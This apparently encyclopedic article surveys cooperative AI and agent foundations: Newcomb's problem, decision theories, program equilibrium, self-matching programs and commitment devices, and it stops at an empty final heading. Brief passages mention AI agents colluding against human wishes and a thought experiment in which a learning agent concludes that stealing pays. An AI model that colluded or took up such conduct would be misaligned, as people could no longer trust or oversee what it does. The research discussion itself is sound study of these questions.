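# Cooperative AI and agent foundations: program equilibrium, fair decision problems and cooperation between artificial agents

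## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and games played by programs

Cooperative AI and agent foundations are research traditions that study, among other things, how artificial agents could cooperate when their interests partly conflict. Cooperative AI uses game theory, machine learning and social science to study how AI systems can reach outcomes that are better for all parties. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave this wide research programme its name. Agent foundations studies the mathematics of idealised agents (logic, decision theory, self-reference). It was at first associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *Embedded Agency*, written there by Demski and Garrabrant (2019), surveyed many of its open problems. The two traditions overlap in the study of games between computer programs that can read each other's code,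 which builds on two older puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma from game theory and Newcomb's problem from philosophy.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two suspects sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each leniency for confessing and testifying against the other. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get credit for the underlying game, which they had two colleagues play a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

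Game theorists replace the prison terms with numbers, or payoffs, where higher is better. Keeping silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives an easy way to remember the payoffs. Each player either takes 1 for himself or gives 3 to the other. If both give, each gets 3. If one takes and the other gives, the taker gets 4 and the giver gets nothing.

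Defecting is better by 1 in either column. It gives 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player who cares only about his own payoff can reach this conclusion without knowing how the other player thinks.

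A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by defecting. Since the definition considers only one player's change at a time, an outcome can be an equilibrium even if both players would prefer a different one, as they would prefer mutual cooperation here.

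Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to allocate. Both value each dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units, whichever fund gives it. Fund 1 values each dollar spent cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 does the same for Town 2. Suppose neither cares about the other's streets. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, compared with 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. These payoffs have the same ranking as those in the table, so both funds spend their money on their own streets.

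If two players expect to play the Prisoner's Dilemma again and care enough about the future, each can threaten to defect forever after the other's first defection, which makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Some games are played only once; Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war. Program games address this one-shot case, where cooperation is harder because neither player can reward or punish the other later.

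### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

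| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under all the main decision theories, the agent should maximise expected value, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what it is evidence for, so it uses the probability that the box is full given each choice. It recommends taking one box, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, whereas taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

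Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes. It evaluates an act by what the act causes, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If that box is full with probability *p*, taking it alone has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any *p*.

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates an act by what would follow if every instance of its decision procedure gave that output. The predictor's accurate model of the agent counts as such an instance, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. FDT therefore recommends taking one box, since the expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

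EDT and FDT agree here, but they part ways over correlations that involve no prediction. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion in the arteries both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. The standard form of EDT advises against smoking, since wanting to light up and doing so is bad news about one's arteries. CDT and FDT advise the agent to go ahead and enjoy it. The lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, contains no model of how the agent decides, so on FDT's account a different decision would leave it just as it was. (Some refined versions of EDT also permit smoking, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

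FDT is the newest of the three theories and the least finished. Applying it requires knowing what else in the world would be different if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working this out. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency* noted that the few academic philosophers who had discussed FDT in public had been largely critical.

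The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to leave rich. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because the contents of the box were already fixed and someone who took one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both. Whether such a problem is a fair test of a decision theory is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a partial reconciliation. A rational person who expects to face the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction. A follower of CDT can accept that advice and still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made. The verdict can therefore depend on whether one is judging the disposition or the act, and a very similar distinction arises when people choose programs to act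 for them.

### Playing against a near-copy

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same. He restated the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money. Two separated people can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves their $1,000. Taking the $1,000 is defection. Each player also faces a version of Newcomb's choice, between taking and leaving a visible $1,000 when nothing they do can bring about their own million. The only difference is that the million depends on a prediction that the agent will leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and on the other player leaving theirs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

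Lewis closes that gap by asking how one might predict a person. A good way is to make a replica of her, put the replica in the same predicament and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks in much the same way is a replica of sorts, and the one most readily available. The prediction in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to come before the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no causal influence on it. Likewise, two prisoners in separate rooms have no causal influence on each other's choices.

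EDT can favour cooperation even when the replica is quite poor. If the two players decide alike with probability *q*, then under EDT leaving the thousand is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking it is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it is better when *q* exceeds 0.5005, barely more than chance. The threshold depends on the stakes. With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, so EDT favours cooperation only when *q* exceeds 2/3.

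Lewis's argument implies that someone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable has the same reason to cooperate with a near-copy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperative reasoning "superrationality". The argument does not show that cooperation is rational, and Lewis himself thought that one should defect however alike the players are, and take both boxes however good the predictor is, for the same causal reason.

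People seldom meet anyone so similar to themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software is routinely copied, and two people on opposite sides of a deal might both use copies of the same agent. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same source code and the same experiences should reason as though it decides for both. They reply that this depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself", and they count the question among the open problems of decision theory.

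### Program games and program equilibrium

A program may have more information about another program than that the two are alike, because it can read the other's code. A program game models this situation formally. Each player in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs and outputs an action, and the players receive the original game's payoffs for those actions. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes player *i*'s payoff as *u*ᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)), where prog₁(prog₂) is the action that the first player's program outputs after reading the second's. The output may also be random, in which case the players compare expected payoffs.

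This game differs from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma only because the programs can read each other's code. If they couldn't, submitting a program would be an indirect way of choosing an action, and defection would dominate as before. With access, my choice of program can change what your program does. If yours cooperates with some opponents and defects against others, I might earn 3 by submitting a program that yours cooperates with, and only 1 by submitting a program that always defects. The dominance argument therefore no longer applies to the choice of program, though it still applies to the choice between the two actions.

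*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the name "program equilibrium" to a choice of programs, one per player, from which no player gains by submitting a different program alone. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. The set-up is older than the name, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites work on it by R. Preston McAfee from 1984. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither player can get a payoff above 1 against an opponent that always defects.

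If each program begins by running the other to find out what it will do, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Neither ever outputs an action, so there are no actions to determine the payoffs. Tennenholtz avoids this by restricting players to a language without loops, so every program is certain to stop. Oesterheld instead allows a default action, such as defection, for any program that never halts. Cooper and colleagues leave the result of a non-halting match undefined and, for their most general programs, add restrictions so that nobody can gain by deliberately failing to halt. No general test can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so an actual contest needs a cruder rule. Filan took part in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for short JavaScript programs on the prediction-market site Manifold, where the rules disqualified any program that ran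 for too long.

The model describes some uses of AI fairly literally. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine that each of the two charitable funds runs on an open-source AI system, perhaps because donors demand transparency. Each fund's code could then respond to the other's, and both funds might give to the climate after all. Cooper and colleagues also mention smart contracts, and language models whose human-written prompts serve as the programs. The model applies only where the owners disclose how their systems work, and Oesterheld notes in his interview with Filan that they can also choose not to.

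In a program game, the people who submit the programs make the choices. Conitzer and Oesterheld see an advantage in this, because ordinary game theory applies to those people unchanged. They also see a limitation, because the approach "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". Even a designer committed to CDT has reason to care how the other program will read the submitted code, since the code causally affects what that program does. The running agent is in a harder position because its opponent already has its code, much as Newcomb's predictor has already filled the box, and only the action is left to decide. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem, and they say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work on it.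 This raises the questions of when agents that know something of each other's workings can cooperate, and whether the designer or the agent counts as the chooser.

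## What the research agendas of the two traditions set out to study

Agent foundations grew out of the effort to make a single, very capable AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Other agents matter in this work mainly because they may copy or predict that system. Cooperative AI began with the study of groups of agents whose goals differ. The published research agendas of the two traditions overlap fairly little, and program games make up much of the overlap.

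### Agent foundations: an agent inside its world

The agent foundations tradition takes its name from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014). MIRI released this agenda that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), along with six supporting papers, including one on decision theory and one on logical uncertainty. MIRI gave the agenda its present title in 2016 to distinguish it from a new agenda on machine learning. MIRI explained in *New paper* (2016) that its research team would from then on divide its time about equally between the two.

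Soares and Fallenstein justify their abstract approach with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how one could, by describing an ideal program that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can do this, but without the idea of a full search nobody could explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein want a comparable description of good decision-making before people build systems smarter than themselves.

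An agent could choose by working out what would happen if it took each available action and picking the best. For a deterministic program, which will in fact take only one of those actions, it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. An agent that compares its own actions while holding the copy's action fixed will choose to defect, although the copy cannot act differently from the agent. They ask for a theory of "logical counterfactuals" that would respect this link, which FDT needs and lacks. Such a theory would have to specify whether a program still counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time.

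Soares and Fallenstein are looking for one procedure that finds the best action in every setting, including those with no clear line between the agent and its environment. In a footnote, they write that game theory "informs, but does not define" this research. They count the work of Barasz and colleagues on programs that prove things about each other among the most promising leads.

Logical uncertainty is a separate topic in the agenda, though it bears on the same games. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose a complex machine inside a box drops a ball into one of two chutes. The theory can handle a reasoner who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not one who knows exactly which machine it is and still can't work out where the ball will land. A program faces the same problem as the second reasoner when it has its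 opponent's full source code but too little time to work out what that code will do.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant treat these difficulties as parts of one problem. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she tries to influence. Alexei resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any of those environments. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same material, and her world may contain copies of her.

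To show what can go wrong, they describe an agent that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent has access to its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

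If there were a proof that taking the 5 yields $5 and taking the 10 yields nothing, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent gets $5. The second half would be true because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof of the statement would thus guarantee its truth, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to establish this. By Löb's theorem (1955), any statement for which such a guarantee can be established is itself provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and thinking for longer would not help.

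*Embedded Agency* discusses a similar problem of self-reference that arises with other agents. Two players learning about each other must each start by giving some probability to what the other will actually do, but each one's behaviour depends on the other's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant describe a 2015 solution by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, the "reflective oracle". This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device, and it answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. An agent with access to the oracle can reason about other agents just as it reasons about the rest of its environment. The solution assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not address logical uncertainty.

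### Cooperative AI: several agents with goals of their own

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI by its purpose of helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They take the agents' basic preferences as given. They call making a machine's preferences match its owner's a "vertical" problem, and leave most of it to alignment research. They study the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between two or more parties whose preferences all count. MIRI's agenda is almost entirely about the vertical problem.

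The authors also come from a different background, in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and they argue, in part, that those fields had studied the wrong games. They sorted papers on multi-agent topics by the kind of game involved and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on games of pure conflict, such as chess and poker, in which nobody can gain by cooperating. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

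The cooperative AI agenda centres on four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. A self-driving car in heavy traffic may need all of these. For example, one car may want to cross several lanes, and another may be willing to let it in only if it will keep moving and not stay in front. Both would gain if the first car could commit to moving on.

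Dafoe and colleagues mention program equilibrium in passing, alongside superrationality, in their discussion of understanding. They call both "more radically cooperative" than standard equilibrium concepts and say that both demand more mutual understanding. Their discussion of commitment is arguably more relevant to program games. They distinguish commitments that one party can make alone from those that need everyone's consent, and unconditional commitments from conditional ones. An unconditional promise to cooperate does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the other player can exploit it. But if one player can commit to cooperating exactly when the other does, the other prefers to cooperate too. Such one-sided conditional commitments are rare in human affairs because they are hard to construct. One example is a compact among US states, each of which promises its electoral votes to the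 winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

A program submitted to a program game is a commitment of this kind, because one player makes it alone and the action it produces depends on the opponent's code. Dafoe and colleagues, however, mostly discuss social and engineering commitment devices: reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and tamper-proof hardware. They also point to cryptographic methods that let the owner of information allow one narrow use of it and keep the rest private. For companies that would never publish their code, such methods may be a more realistic way to achieve mutual knowledge than full disclosure.

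### Two agendas that draw on both

In the same year, Clifton (2020) combined the two literatures in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case outcomes from AI. His subject is catastrophic conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society as the industrial revolution did. He expects such systems to differ from human negotiators in their ability to make credible commitments, modify themselves and model each other.

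One of Clifton's examples shows how much the last of these might help. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by *c*. Their expected payoffs from war are *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust the same simulation of the war, they can let one run of it decide who gets the territory. Their expected payoffs are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, which is *c* more for each side than war. The bargain works only if both sides accept the estimate of *p* and keep to the result, so Clifton thinks private information and broken promises are the more serious causes of war.

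He devotes part of the agenda to "open-source game theory", the study of agents that can read each other's code, and mostly raises open questions. He asks how someone could construct cooperative programs automatically beyond simple two-player games, when the owners would want to take part, and what happens if each side sees only some of the other's code. Even full access may not be enough. Suppose two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each may read in the other's code that it will output "cooperate", but neither can verify that the other's arm will press the corresponding button.

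Clifton is also unsure that transparency is always good. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each has a reason to throw out their steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Transparency makes such commitments more tempting, but it can also let a rival notice the preparations in time to prevent a disaster. Clifton asks when each effect dominates.

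The last part of the agenda, on the foundations of rational agency, is the closest to MIRI's work. It gives the same account of logical uncertainty and applies it to program games, since a program's output is a logical fact that a reader may be unable to work out. It cites a theory from MIRI for assigning probabilities to such facts, and notes that the theory has flaws when agents use it to make decisions. It also warns that the formal tools may be of limited use for understanding the AI systems that people actually build, particularly "black-box machine learning systems". Critics had already raised this point about MIRI's research. It also applies to much of the theory of program games, because an agent learns far less from reading another agent's neural network weights than from reading a ten-line program.

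Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda starts from game theory and moves towards agent foundations. It begins with repeated games, which work for people as well as machines, and then covers games in which players give up options step by step, as in disarmament. The later topics, which suit software better, are cooperation between copies, cooperation by reading each other's code, and the beliefs of an agent that can't tell which of several copies it is. The agenda ends with equilibrium selection, because nearly every method on the list allows many outcomes and doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

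They open with an argument that aligning each AI system separately is not enough. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality *q* is the lower of the two choices. Humanity cares only about *q*. Each agent cares about *q* as well, but receives a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if the levels are equal. Game theorists know this game as the Traveler's Dilemma. Here are the payoffs for four of the eight levels, with the row agent's first:

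| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 loses 1 in quality but collects the whole bonus instead of half of it, and ends up with 10. The other agent now gets 6, and could get 9 by dropping to 5. The same holds at every level above 0, because an agent that goes one below the other always loses 1 in quality and gains 2 from the bonus. At 0, neither agent can go lower, and an agent that raised its level alone would lose its half of the bonus without improving the service. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0. Each agent gets 2 instead of 9, and humanity gets nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that standard learning algorithms would also end up there.

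The agents' payoffs never differ by more than 4. With a thousand quality levels, the same bonus would be trivial in comparison, but quality would still fall to 0. What matters is the size of the bonus relative to a single step. If the bonus were 1, an agent that dropped a level would lose 1 and gain only a half, so both agents choosing 7 would be an equilibrium. A slight conflict of interest can therefore ruin the outcome, but does not always do so. The example is awkward for MIRI's original programme because each of these agents would look like an almost complete success at alignment.

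### The designer's standpoint and the agent's standpoint

Program equilibrium concerns which program a designer should submit. It leaves open how the running program, as the agent, should reason, and Conitzer and Oesterheld refer readers to Demski and Garrabrant on that question.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why the designer's question is easier. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare the results, but only after dividing the world into an agent and an environment where other agents could take its place, which is most of the difficulty. In a choice between $5 and $10, an outside observer can see that a program that takes the $10 does better. The agent inside has no other programs to compare, so it has to evaluate an action that its own code will not produce, and its reasoning fails at that step.

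Conitzer and Oesterheld grant that the designer's standpoint may be the appropriate one, because people do design these systems. They still want a theory for the agent, partly for practical reasons. Developers now train AI systems more often than they write out decision rules, and choosing a training method is not the same as choosing the resulting program. Ideally, a learning system would discover a cooperative program by itself. In the experiments they cite, however, standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in both program games and repeated games.

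More trial and error might not fix this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that learns by occasionally trying a random action, and that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go well for the agent, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. The agent would then learn that stealing is beneficial. But if it adopted stealing as a regular policy, the interviewer would see this in its code and reject it. The agent learns the effects of a single theft, but not of being the kind of agent that steals. A designer would avoid this mistake by comparing whole programs.

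### People, money and recent work

A small number of people connect the two traditions. Caspar Oesterheld helped draft the foundational part of Clifton's agenda before he and Vincent Conitzer wrote their own at Carnegie Mellon University. Oesterheld and Conitzer also worked with MIRI's Abram Demski on a learning method that leads to behaviour like EDT's.

Much of the money for cooperative AI research has come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gave $500,000 to set up Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon for 2021 to 2025. Conitzer and Oesterheld also thank Polaris Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, for support. The laboratory's subject seems to be an exception among the foundation's grants, since it is the only one of the twelve projects on the foundation's December 2024 list whose description mentions decision theory. Several later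 grants fund experiments with large language models, including $450,000 to study how they negotiate and cooperate in conversation.

Research on agent foundations also continues outside MIRI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the criticism that AIXI cannot represent an agent that is part of its own environment. Cole Wyeth is at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter, who invented AIXI, is at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. They studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and proved that some of the failures critics had described informally do occur. They also assessed how far variants of AIXI have come towards a working theory of embedded agency.

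On the cooperative side, the foundation's first technical report was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025). Its 44 authors include Clifton, Conitzer, Oesterheld and three of the people who wrote the 2020 agenda with Dafoe. None of the 44 lists MIRI as an affiliation. The report sorts failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people would rather they did not. Its first recommendation is that developers, who test AI systems one at a time, start testing how the systems behave together.

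The older theory has a modest place in this programme. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Tennenholtz and by Barasz and colleagues on how transparency could help agents trust each other, and they include the argument for cooperating with near-copies among the ways to avoid conflict. They add that most results on transparency and commitment are still theoretical, and that agents reading each other's code had "yet to find practical applications". They ask for versions of these methods that real systems could run.

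## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves

The simplest way to cooperate in a program game is to submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

### The program and the proof

Tennenholtz writes the program in three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
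```

The first line compares P1 and P2, the texts of the two submitted programs, character by character. Neither program runs the other, so there is no danger of an endless loop. DO selects an action, and the two numbers after it are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, so (1,0) means certain cooperation. If the texts differ, the second line selects certain defection. The third line ends the program.

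Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Alice submits a different program instead, Bob's program finds that the texts differ and defects. Alice then gets 1 if her program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises. She can get at most 1 by changing her program, compared with 3 by keeping it. The same is true of Bob, so the two matching programs are in equilibrium.

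Alice would still prefer to defect while Bob cooperates, which would give her 4. But Bob's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates back, so no program can exploit it.

Howard's (1988) *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this with the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with the label. A mutant that has the label but doesn't help can exploit the rest. The matching program's label is the program itself, so nothing can have the label and behave differently.

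Howard also imagined a tournament between five matching programs and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. If mutual cooperation gives each program 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, each defector scores 9. Each matching program scores 17, because it gets 3 points against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors.

### How a program can recognise its own text

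In Tennenholtz's version, the computer holds both programs as files and can compare them. He credits John von Neumann with the underlying idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that programs can read. If a program receives only its opponent's code, it needs another way to get its own code. It can't contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would be as long as the whole program, leaving no room for the instructions.

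In Howard's solution, the program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It uses the quoted passage to check both parts of the opponent's text. The first part must be identical to the passage, and the rest must be the passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes.

He also wrote this as a working program of 37 lines in BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as stored data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through the stored lines twice. The first time, it checks the opponent's instructions against them. The second time, it adds the word DATA in front of each line and checks the opponent's data. Barasz and colleagues call this technique "quining". The diagonal lemma, a theorem of logic, similarly allows formulas to refer to themselves without circularity.

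### Discovery, and Binmore's objection

The economist R. Preston McAfee described the matching program in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard discovered the paper only as his own article was about to be printed. Conitzer and Oesterheld also credit Ariel Rubinstein, who presented the result in 1998, and Tennenholtz, who presented it in 2004 as an instance of program equilibrium.

Howard wanted to clarify Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. The argument raises difficult questions about free will and causation, which Howard avoided by replacing the players with programs. He took the idea of letting the programs read each other from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full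 text) written on their foreheads.

Binmore himself did not think that such players should cooperate. He argued in *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) that a rational player must be able to exploit an opponent's bad play, and Barasz and colleagues note that his analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. He took a similar view of human players in *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), where he wrote that a player in any game can only look for the best reply to what the others are doing. He also rejected the belief that people can reliably read each other's strategic intentions, which game theorists call the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and observed that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit.

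The point about deceit does not affect the theorem, because the rules of a program game guarantee that each program receives the other's real code, but it matters in applications, where a company could publish one program and run another. The theorem is also consistent with the demand for best replies, because when the players choose programs, the matching program is a best reply to itself. Someone who shares Binmore's view of the actions can therefore still submit the matching program.

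### Which payoffs program equilibria can reach

Tennenholtz proved a general result about what players can achieve in this way, called a folk theorem because it resembles the folk theorems for repeated games. It uses a player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to if that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well.

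According to the theorem, a combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if the players can produce it by each choosing an action or randomising independently, and if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. In a two-player game no other payoffs are possible, since each player can guarantee their minimax payoff by submitting a program that ignores the opponent's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program always defects.

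To reach a given outcome, both players submit the same program, which stores an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment to use against each. The program checks which player it is acting for and compares the two submitted texts. If they match, it plays that player's agreed strategy. Otherwise, it plays the punishment, which holds the other player to their minimax payoff. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the agreement already gives each of them at least their minimax payoff.

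Suppose Alice cooperates with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*. Cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, so Alice's expected payoff is 3*q* + 1 − *p* and Bob's is 3*p* + 1 − *q*. Both are at least 1 whenever neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. Any such pair of probabilities is possible in equilibrium.

For example, the shared program might always cooperate when it acts for Alice, but only two-thirds of the time when it acts for Bob. Alice then gets 3 × 2/3 = 2, and Bob gets 3 + 1/3 = 3⅓. Alice would do better if both always cooperated, but if she submits any other program, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The shared program could even cooperate only one-third of the time for Bob, which would give Alice exactly 1 and Bob 3⅔.

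The theorem thus allows both equal and very unequal agreements, and doesn't determine which the players will choose. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) points out that in some games the theorem also allows outcomes that are worse for everyone than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the threatened punishment can be harsher than anything that would happen without programs.

With more than two players, if one player alone changes their program, all the others punish that player. The theorem does not cover players who change their programs together. Barasz and colleagues cite later work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria that can also withstand such coalitions.

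### Conditional commitments

Programs are one way to make a commitment that depends on someone else's commitment. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) developed a more general theory that also covers contracts, advertisements and instructions to agents. They call all of these "commitment devices".

Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to doing the same as the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. If both commit to doing the same, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and nothing determines which will occur. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each device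 respond to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces. An advertisement must therefore specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple whose dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only if the other side's lawyer is also flexible. The lawyers know each other's types. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching. Either spouse may also go without a lawyer. Their general theory requires this option, so commitment is voluntary.

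Their folk theorem covers outcomes that Tennenholtz's does not, as the following game shows:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would like to take turns getting the 10, but they play only once. If they randomise independently, they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so their highest equal payoff is an average of 3⅛ each, when both fight with probability 5/8. If a shared coin toss decided who fights, each would average 5.

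The players can create such a coin toss themselves. Each commits to the agreement and secretly picks the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player fights and the second relinquishes, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. A player who picks at random makes the result fair whatever the other picks. If either player refuses the agreement, the other fights, so a player who refuses gets at most 2. Kalai and colleagues used a more general lottery to show that, in any two-player game, commitments can achieve any payoffs that the players could get with a shared random signal, as long as both get at least their minimax payoffs. They studied what is mathematically possible and left open which of their devices would be natural in real life.

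### Two charitable funds
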